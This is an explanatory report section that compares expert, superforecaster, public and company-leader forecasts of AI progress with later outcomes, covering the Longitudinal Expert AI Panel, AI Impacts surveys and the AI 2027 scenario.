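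### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its panel in June 2025 and surveys its members monthly. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that 339 experts took part in the first three rounds: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public, many of whom had been unusually diligent in earlier studies.

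The institute designed the panel to avoid some weaknesses of earlier surveys. It gives members the current value of each quantity, asks for their 25th and 75th percentiles as well as a median, and links part of their pay to accuracy. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, and superforecasters spent a median of 90 minutes.

Only about one in fourteen of the experts on the institute's lists took part, which could have biased the sample. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many members worry about AI, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents, while staff of the top AI companies made up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents. The results hardly changed when Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for such differences. Computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and industry staff also gave much the same forecasts, so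 a different mix of professions probably wouldn't have changed the overall forecasts much.

However, experts disagreed widely. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in the forecasts to differences between people and the other half to each person's uncertainty. So even when the median forecast turns out to be far too low, a sizeable minority may have been right.

#### FrontierMath

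In the summer of 2025, the median expert expected the best FrontierMath score to be 75% at the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more. The score had reached 94% by September 2026, more than four years before the forecast date.

Some of that gap came from Epoch AI's corrections to the test, since 75% may have been impossible for any system on the faulty first version. But the corrections can't explain why the experts expected progress to take five years, because by the end of 2025 the best system was probably solving most of the problems that had no errors.

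#### LiveCodeBench Pro

The panel's next large underestimate was on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd gives a higher best score of 53% by the end of 2025.

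The experts evidently underestimated progress, but the test is a poor measure of the size of their error. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard section had only 15 problems. The experts' forecasts therefore amounted to two solved problems for 2026 and five for 2030. When the institute wrote the question, the top four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, which is five times as many as any one of those models but only two more than they had solved together.

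With so few problems, luck matters a great deal. A model able to solve 20% of problems like these would get at least five out of 15 about one time in six. Because the benchmark's problems change over time and the question counts the highest score on any set, chance can only raise the final answer. Few of the experts seem to have allowed for this, as a careful forecaster would have.

#### The 80% time horizon

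Forecasts of METR's time horizons show more clearly which trend the panel had in mind. The survey of April and May 2026 began with the longest 80% horizon at 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians:

| Group | Longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

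Starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April, doubling every seven months gives 3.4 hours at the end of the year, the same as the experts' median forecast. Doubling every four months gives 6.4 hours. The median forecast therefore matched the old seven-month trend, three months after METR had estimated much faster doubling for recent models.

The starting figure was also out of date, because METR published the Mythos preview's horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes three days before the survey closed. Even the seven-month trend leads from there to about seven hours by the end of the year. Few panel members could have known the new figure when they answered, but a forecaster who knew that METR publishes results some time after a model appears could have allowed for improvement not yet measured.

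The experts' longer-range forecast is harder to defend. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 takes 1.2 doublings over three to four years. That is one doubling every 29 to 39 months, at least four times the old trend's doubling time. The superforecasters' medians imply one every 10 to 20 months. Medians from two separate questions don't necessarily describe any one person's view, but together they imply growth close to the old trend in 2026 and much slower growth afterwards.

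### Whether superforecasters have changed their minds

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave lower probabilities than experts to the advances that then occurred. But by the spring of 2026, their median date for the eight-hour horizon was two years earlier than the experts', and their median year for AGI was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. Both groups forecast nearly the same horizon for the end of 2026, so they differ mostly on whether progress will last.

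The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the two groups. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

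Superforecasters were the most optimistic group about AI's progress at forecasting. ForecastBench compares AI systems' predictions with a baseline that superforecasters set in 2024. Superforecasters' median date for AI to beat that baseline was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably drawn level, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026).

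Good Judgment, the company that employs many superforecasters, rejected the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* argued that matching a two-year-old baseline is different from matching people who are forecasting now, and that the statistical adjustment linking the two becomes less reliable every month. That is a fair objection to saying that AI equals the best human forecasters. It is a weaker defense of the panel's dates, since the question was about the 2024 baseline. But the question asked when AI would beat that baseline, and AI has only matched it, so none of the dates has been proved wrong yet.

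### How a superforecaster used a trend

Superforecasters do consider trends. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland describes forecasting the share of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars would provide. He first checked the question's definitions and whether the starting figure of 0.27% had been measured the way the institute would measure the result. He then looked at how other technologies had spread and concluded that driverless cars were near the start of the steep part of an S-curve.

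The superforecaster Mayland extrapolated from 0.27%, doubling it every year to get 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. The median expert expected much faster growth, to 7.3% in 2027. Mayland thought the experts were giving too little weight to regulation and to the work of expanding city by city.

He also imagined that his forecast had proved too high or too low and asked what the likely cause would be. It could be too high if a safety incident halted growth for a year, which matters a lot when the quantity is doubling. It could be too low because Tesla might suddenly turn cars already on the road into driverless taxis. This kind of check helps a forecaster set a range, but not choose a growth rate.

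Across the whole panel, people with low forecasts were more inclined to distrust trends. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) analysed members' reasons for their forecasts of how many papers in physics, materials science and medicine would use AI in 2030. Many members with high forecasts pointed to rapid growth between 2015 and 2022, while those with low forecasts often questioned whether past growth was a good guide. When asked whether AI would help solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, people with low forecasts often cited how rarely such problems are solved, while those with high forecasts cited AI's rising test scores.

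### Out-of-date starting figures

The panel's forecast of AI use at work was too low mainly because members started from a low estimate, not because of how they extrapolated from it. They saw a paper's estimate that generative AI assisted 2% of American working hours in late 2024. A later revision of the paper gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. Most forecasters expected about 4% by the end of 2025, according to Todd, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

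The forecasters had therefore expected AI use to double within about a year. If the revised estimate is right, it rose by only 40%, so they expected too much change, even though they underestimated the level of use. The revised range is wide, from 1.6% to 6.6%, so the true growth is uncertain.

Outdated or mistaken starting figures also affected the forecasts of revenue and time horizons, and some of the SWE-bench Verified forecasts. For a quantity that doubles every few months, a starting figure that is four months old can matter as much as the choice of growth rate. Forecasters can correct for this by checking when each figure was measured and extending the trend from that date. Survey organisers could do the same before presenting the figures.

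### Todd's comparison of the groups

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most. Experts had done better but were still too slow, and company leaders had been somewhat too fast. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, so some of Todd's own forecasts can be set beside the experts' medians:

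| Question | Median expert | Todd | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, 2030 | 75% | 97% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), end of 2026 | 14% | 23% | at least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |

Todd did better than the median expert on all three, but two of Todd's five formal forecasts were still far too low, including the FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2026. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or slow to the earlier rate. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the two trends, and progress then followed the faster one.

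Choosing a median between two plausible trends can be reasonable. If each trend is equally likely, such a forecast should turn out too low about half the time. But the same uncertainty affects every question, so someone who does this for mathematics, programming and time horizons will probably be too low on all of them or too high on all of them. The ranges around such forecasts should be wide enough to include both trends, and on two questions Todd's were not.

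The superforecasters, experts and members of the public in Todd's comparison also all answered during the same period of fast progress, so their errors are not independent evidence that people underestimate AI. Several of the forecasts were for the end of 2026 or for 2030, so a fair count of errors in each direction won't be possible until those dates.

Todd says that by the end of 2025 the forecasts no longer fell halfway between the two trends, and that they were more accurate from then on. Cotra's 24-hour forecast in January 2026 was still halfway between them, and it looked much too low within weeks, even though Cotra had been one of the most accurate forecasters for 2025.

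The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, wrote in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI systems' ability to program on their own had improved faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. Three of its staff had finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the AI Digest survey for 2025, according to the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Their worst errors that year were overestimates.

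### Forecasts for the end of 2026

AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. The questions don't resolve until the end of December, but Manifold, a play-money prediction site, has markets on some of them.

Manifold's market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* suggests that traders had adjusted more than the expert panel. In March 2026, they put a 53% chance on a doubling time below four months and only 8% on one above six and a half months. METR's estimate in November was about 3.6 months. Weeks after the March odds, the panel's median year-end forecast matched a doubling time of seven months.

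Traders also expected higher FrontierMath scores than the experts did. In October 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >80% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* put the probability at 41%, while the median expert's latest forecast was a score of 75% at the end of 2030. In January 2026, Cotra expected a score of about 80% by the end of the year. The traders' and Cotra's forecasts were closer than the experts', but still too low.

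Forecasters were further off on FrontierMath Tier 4, the additional set of research-level problems. In February 2026, the odds in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* implied a median best score of about 64% by the end of the year and a 13% chance of a score of 80% or more. A model from Anthropic reached 88% in June. Corrections to faulty problems may have raised that score, and only 24 people had traded in the market. But these traders knew about the faster trend and still thought a result this high was unlikely.

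## Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four large surveys asking AI researchers when machines will match people. The most quoted result is the year by which researchers see an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That year moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

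AI Impacts asked other respondents about "full automation of labour", which means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions concern what is feasible, not what employers adopt. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give the even-odds years from the first three surveys:

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
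|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years in the next 14 months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Surveying authors from six conferences and journals in 2023, instead of two, doesn't explain the 13-year change, because authors from the original two gave very similar answers to the rest.

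The fourth survey, in December 2024, had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

### Who answers

In 2023, AI Impacts emailed everyone it could reach who had published in the six venues the year before. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 15% of the people contacted took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a response rate of 4% for a similar recent survey and somewhat more than 15% for 2016. AI Impacts described the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people with strong opinions.

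Respondents to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) received $50 regardless of their answers, because a pilot had shown that payment brought in more replies. The survey took a median of 16 minutes. To keep it short, AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of the questions, including only four of the 39 about particular tasks.

The respondents were not quite typical of the researchers contacted. Researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, which is a drawback because companies build the leading systems. Those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely, though citation counts made no significant difference to the dates people gave. People who had studied in Asia were also less likely to respond, and they expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others, so correcting for their lower response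 rate would bring the date forward slightly. The way AI Impacts worded the questions and combined the answers had a much larger effect than any of these differences.

### From three answers to a curve

Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Their median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years. The other half estimated the probability that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years.

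Each person supplied three points, and Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to them, a smooth curve that starts at zero on the day of the survey and rises towards 100%. They then averaged the probabilities on everyone's curves for each future year. The average reached 50% in 2047.

The headline year is therefore not the median researcher's answer. If three people give chances of 5%, 30% and 95% for the same year, the average is 43% and the median is 30%. Averaging the dates instead would not have worked, because the survey team recorded answers of "never" as 100 million years, which would have made the average wait for full automation of labour about 784,000 years.

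*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 data to test how much these choices matter. Adamczewski prefers to combine the two questions with equal weight, take the median probability instead of the average, and use more flexible curves that pass through all three of a person's points.

| Version | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
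|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The recalculated even-odds year for occupations is slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The type of curve hardly affected the results, although the gamma curves fitted some people's answers very badly. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%. Taking the median instead of the average mostly changes the early and late ends of the combined curve. Adamczewski found that both methods give a similar year for a 50% chance when each question is analyzed separately. So nearly all of the move from 2047 to 2073 comes from including the question about occupations.

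Adamczewski argues for combining the two dates into one figure because people will remember only one anyway, and they tend to pick the earlier. Of seven academic works that cited either date from the 2023 survey, six gave only the every-task date, and none gave only the every-occupation date. But the combined date, 2073, falls in the middle of a large disagreement. When asked how likely full automation was by 2080 or 2100, many respondents answered close to 0% and many others close to 100%, with few in between. Reporting both dates and the gap between them would be more informative.

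### How the wording changes the answer

Asking for a date and asking for a probability should give the same forecast, and so should asking about all tasks and asking about all occupations. Adamczewski's tables of the unprocessed answers show that neither holds. The median responses were:

| Question | When asked for a date | When asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 50% chance in 20 years | 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 years |
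| Every occupation | 50% chance in 70 years | 2% within 20 years, 10% within 50 years |

In the 2023 survey, the date by which AI would have an even chance of being able to do every task was about 2040 when respondents were asked for a year and about 2057 when they were asked for a probability, which is twice as long a wait. Grace and colleagues don't know which form of the question is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. The 2022 survey combined them in the same way, so the gap between the forms doesn't undermine the shift in forecasts from 2022 to 2023.

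The gap between tasks and occupations is harder to explain. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. Part of the gap may arise because only the every-task question included the assumption that nothing seriously disrupts scientific activity. Some respondents may also have considered whether employers would replace their staff, despite the instructions.

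Another possible reason is that respondents asked about occupations first had to think about specific jobs. They gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. They most often chose jobs in computing and mathematics, ahead of science and healthcare, perhaps because they knew best what was difficult about work like their own. Since then, AI has made some of its fastest measured progress in programming and mathematics.

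*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats such framing effects as a well-documented weakness of expert surveys. These effects show that survey answers are unstable, but only forecasts whose outcomes are known can show whether the answers are too early or too late.

### Scoring the task forecasts

Levermore (2023) checked the 2016 survey's forecasts for narrow tasks against what AI systems had publicly achieved by 1 March 2023. The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. By Levermore's count, the surveyed researchers had expected AI to reach nine milestones by then, and it had reached ten.

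Levermore also tested whether the forecasts were consistently too early or too late. Making every expected wait 1.5 times longer worsened the score to 0.26, and making every wait 1.5 times shorter worsened it to 0.29. If the forecasts had been consistently far off in either direction, one of these changes should have improved the score. This is reasonable evidence that the 2016 forecasts were about right on average, though not very precise. But the count stops two weeks before the release of GPT-4, and it doesn't cover the forecasts researchers made in 2022.

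The 2022 and 2023 surveys both included 32 of the tasks, whether or not AI could already do them. From 2022 to 2023, the year by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do a task moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year. Some of the 2022 forecasts for writing and programming were clearly too late.

Grace and colleagues' comparison of the two surveys makes it possible to work out how late, at a minimum. Among people who were asked for dates, the average wait for simple Python programs fell by about two and a half years from one survey to the next. (This average leaves out the most extreme answers.) Nobody can expect a wait of less than zero, so the average in 2022 must have been at least two and a half years. The same reasoning gives these limits:

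| Task | Fall in average wait, 2022 to 2023 | Average date in 2022 was no earlier than |
|---|---|---|
| Give good answers to factual questions that have no settled answer | 5.0 years | mid-2027 |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program, from a description and examples | 2.5 years | late 2024 |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 1.2 years | late 2023 |

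GPT-4 could do all three in March 2023. The forecasts were further off than that date suggests, because the survey counted a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could achieve it within a year if it tried.

These three tasks are a biased sample, since chatbots turned out to do all of them well. Researchers also lengthened some of their forecasts. The average predicted wait for AI to work out the physical laws of a virtual world by experimenting in it rose by 3.5 years, so the 2023 respondents apparently thought their predecessors had been too optimistic.

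Some later forecasts look more accurate. In 2023, researchers gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI would build a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tune a language model without help. By early 2026, AI agents could write a C compiler, so they could presumably build such a website too. That is about two years before the even-odds date, but the error is modest because an even chance by 2028 allows for earlier success. The forecasts about mathematics were much further off.

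### Unsolved problems in mathematics

The 2023 survey added a question about when AI could solve a long-standing unsolved problem without further human input. The problem would come from a list such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Respondents gave AI even odds of doing this by 2050, a later date than for any of the other 38 tasks.

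The surveyed researchers thought AI would routinely prove new theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 22 years. That forecast had hardly changed since 2022, even though Minerva had raised the best score on the MATH benchmark from 7% to 50% just before the 2022 survey closed, and GPT-4 had come out afterward. According to Todd, the median estimate in the December 2024 survey for when AI would solve an unsolved problem was about 2054, so the expected date had become slightly later.

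On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that a smooth outside force can make the equations produce infinite speeds. On 20 November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof, made with extensive help from AI, that this can happen even without an outside force.

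On the same day, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines long, in a language that lets a computer check every step. The community that maintains the language certified the proof the next day.

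The survey question specified "without more input from humans", a condition these results meet to different degrees. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't strictly qualify, because Alpöge guided the approach until near the end, when Claude got ahead. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof comes closer, but Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The survey's list was also broader than the Millennium problems, and Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Even on a strict reading, a median of 2054 now looks more than two decades too late.

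Todd also did poorly on this question, giving a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027. His forecast has a Brier score of 0.86 and a logarithmic score of −2.66, about as bad as Paul Christiano's forecast for the Olympiad gold medal. Todd had not expected FrontierMath scores to rise so fast, and had thought solving hard problems with known answers might be much easier for AI than finding new ideas.

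Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who correctly predicted this kind of progress. When he made the prediction in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt's prediction shows that someone could take the possibility seriously a year in advance, though one correct prediction doesn't show that he forecasts well in general.

A base rate would have improved the forecast only a little. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems, the Poincaré conjecture, in the 24 years before the 2024 survey, a rate of about 4% a year. The researchers gave AI an even chance by 2054, which is equivalent to a steady chance of about 2.3% a year. They therefore expected AI to solve such problems more slowly than people had, although the survey's list was longer. Even at 4% a year, the chance for 2025 and 2026 together would be only about 8%, close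 to Todd's figure.

Trend extrapolation couldn't be applied directly either, because the number of famous problems solved by AI had always been zero. A forecaster had to extend the scores on problems with known answers and judge whether the same skill would work on unsolved problems. It did work in mathematics, perhaps because a computer can check a proof even if nobody knew the answer beforehand. That success is much weaker evidence about tasks such as installing the wiring in a new house, which the 2023 respondents expected AI to manage in 17 years.

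### What the surveys measure

The respondents are experts in building AI but, as far as Grace and colleagues know, have no unusual skill at forecasting. They answered questions on several subjects in about 15 minutes and earned nothing extra for accuracy, whereas members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel spend longer on each survey and earn more if they are accurate. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had previously thought "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence might arrive.

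AI researchers also seem to underestimate how much they disagree. When asked for the chance of high-level machine intelligence within 20 years, the middle 70% of respondents gave answers from 4% to 75%. Yet only 10% of those asked thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when it would arrive.

Careful recruitment makes the surveys a good record of opinion in the field, but it cannot fix these problems. Because the questions have stayed almost identical, a 13-year shift is good evidence that researchers changed their minds. It is much weaker evidence that human-level AI had become 13 years closer, since AI Impacts could have moved the same people's answers by 17 years by asking for probabilities instead of dates.

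AI Impacts defends collecting researchers' guesses by arguing that governments already bet on the future when they decide whether to regulate a technology. Without a trustworthy model, it argues, the guesses of thousands of informed people may be better than those of the official who has to decide. It also calls the results rough estimates and advises against acting on the exact numbers.

Forecasts depend heavily on which informed people are surveyed. Half of the respondents to AI Digest's survey for 2025 expected the every-task milestone by 2030, 17 years before the AI Impacts date of 2047. AI Digest's respondents had chosen to enter a forecasting contest, whereas AI Impacts wrote to published researchers regardless of their interest in the question.

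## Forecasts that were too fast

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work" that a person can do. Twenty years later, no machine could hold an ordinary conversation. Machines still can't do every job 61 years after the forecast, so the wait is already more than three times as long as Simon expected.

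Simon had made a similar error before. In 1958 he and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. That took 39 years, almost four times as long as they had predicted.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website by AI Forecast Ledger, marks his prediction as missed. The number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024.

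Hinton's advice was clearly bad, but the number of radiologists doesn't show how well AI reads scans. Radiologists also carry out procedures and advise other doctors, so demand for them can grow even if software matches them on some kinds of scan. Hinton's forecast of how well AI would read scans is hard to score because he didn't name a test or a type of scan.

Companies working on driverless cars were more specific:

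| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016 | Fully driverless cars in ride-hailing service by 2021 | Its self-driving partner, Argo AI, shut down in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, co-founder of Lyft, September 2016 | Driverless cars provide most Lyft rides within five years | Almost none by 2021 |
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | "Over a million robotaxis on the road" in 2020 | Tesla's first paid rides began in June 2025, with an employee in the car |

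Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to other cities. The forecasts were much further off about how widely driverless cars would be used. Driverless cars provided about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in 2024. Even if that share doubles every year, as the superforecaster Dan Mayland assumed when he extrapolated from it, it won't pass half until about 2032, roughly a decade after Zimmer's date.

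### Company leaders' dates

In April 2024 Musk guessed, wrongly, that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss too, but that is debatable. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged their own prediction, that coding agents would start to transform programming in 2025, to be fairly accurate. By September, Anthropic's coding agent was earning revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year.

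Of the five forecasts the website has settled, it counts only one as correct. That isn't a usable base rate for predictions about AI, because the site picks the most attention-grabbing ones and grades them simply as right or wrong. The one success it lists is Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecast of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome he gave a probability of only about 16%.

The most disputed prediction is about programming. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be "writing 90% of the code" in three to six months. He added that it might be writing "essentially all of the code" within a year, according to ITPro's *Anthropic Labs chief Mike Krieger claims Claude is essentially writing itself*.

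If Amodei meant all code everywhere, the forecast was far too fast. In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive put the share of AI-written code at his company at 30%. After the deadline passed in September, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot to grade the forecast, and it gave an F. The chatbot estimated from industry surveys that AI had generated 20% to 25% of the code that went into use. A chatbot's summary is weak evidence, but the true figure would have to be several times higher for the forecast to have been right.

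If Amodei meant Anthropic, his forecast was months too early. He later said that the 90% figure was "absolutely true now" within the company and at some of its customers, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published about seven months after the prediction, Redwood Research doubted that this was true even at Anthropic. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, said he had written no code himself for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*), so the twelve-month prediction came true early for him, at least.

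The share of code AI writes is also a poor measure of how much it helps. In autumn 2025, AI was probably writing more than half of the code Anthropic kept, yet employees said it made them only 20% to 40% faster.

Todd concludes that company leaders were too optimistic, but only a little. Someone who assumed that anything they promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. That rule fits Amodei's coding forecast if the forecast was about Anthropic. But the rule comes from 18 months of unusually fast progress, and it would have underestimated the delay in Simon's chess forecast, which took almost four times as long as predicted to come true.

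#### Anthropic's date for powerful AI

Anthropic's boldest forecast has not yet been resolved. In March 2025, the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI systems" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, and described them as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Under Todd's rule, a two-year forecast could take two to six years to come true, which would put these systems as late as 2031.

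Ryan Greenblatt's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published by Redwood Research in late 2025, gave this forecast about a 6% chance of coming true. Anthropic had published no intermediate predictions, so Greenblatt worked out what would probably have to happen first. AI would have to make research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost three times as fast by June and about five times as fast by September, then automate research engineering completely by December.

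It is hard to tell how far reality fell behind this path. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average fourfold speed-up in coding, which would be ahead of schedule. But in August Daniel Kokotajlo, allowing for employees' tendency to overestimate, put the true figure at about two, which would be well behind schedule. His median date for AI that a company would value above all its human programmers was then November 2027, so he didn't expect full automation by December 2026 either.

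Greenblatt mainly argued that Anthropic's date required much faster progress than the measured trend. METR's trend implied that by the end of 2026, AI would complete 16-hour tasks half the time and three-hour tasks 80% of the time. A model passed the three-hour mark by May, so the trend he used was too slow. He may still turn out to be right that Anthropic's date was too early.

### How the authors of *AI 2027* graded it

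*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a future in which AI automates programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Unlike most scenarios, it included enough numbers to check it against actual progress.

The pace multiplier for a prediction in AI 2027 is the actual speed of change divided by the speed in the scenario. For example, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario had the leading company reaching $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached that valuation in October. The rise took about six months instead of two, so the multiplier is about a third.

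The results for 2025 varied widely:

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Lifland and Kokotajlo's overall figure of about 65% depends on how they combined the measures. They averaged first within categories, such as computing power and revenue, and then across them, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Seven of those predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to give computing power less weight because they were much more uncertain about what AI would be able to do with a given amount of it.

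The forecasters' published graph of METR's time horizons contained an error, so they also had to decide which curve counted as their prediction. Progress was at 66% of the predicted pace when measured against the published curve, but at 104% when measured against a typical run of their model. The second comparison is reasonable if the aim is to test the model, but readers who had relied on the graph would still have expected progress that was too fast.

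Assessments of the scenario differed. *Checking in on AI-2027* called its 85% forecast for SWE-bench Verified remarkably close, crediting a Claude model with 82% in September 2025. The AI Digest survey recorded a best score of only 80.9% at the end of that year, so the 82% presumably came from running the test under more favorable conditions.

The estimate of 65% later rose to 75%. By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the method. Some of that increase may not reflect faster progress, because the update dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, which had been among the worst. It also dropped some forecasts of computing power, which would tend to lower the estimate.

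Their regrading also found clear misses outside AI capability. They saw no sign that China had brought its AI projects together by mid-2026 and made acquiring computing power a priority, as it had in the scenario. Their largest error was about how much the public would care about AI.

#### Why the most likely year is not the median

*AI 2027* was too fast partly because it used 2027, the single year in which human-level AI seemed most likely to arrive (the mode). The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives later medians for two co-authors when *AI 2027* was published, 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland.

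The most likely year can come before the median because AI could arrive many years late but only a few years early. Suppose a forecaster gives AI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 11% in 2029, and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total passes 50%. This forecaster thinks there is a 74% chance that a scenario set in 2027 will prove too fast.

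The authors' medians imply a rough expected pace. If the scenario reaches human-level AI about two and a half years after publication, a median in mid-2028 implies progress at about 80% of the scenario's pace, and one in mid-2031 implies about 40%. The measured pace of 65% to 75% falls between the two, closer to Kokotajlo's 80%. So far, progress has been slower than in the scenario, but its authors' actual forecasts have held up well.

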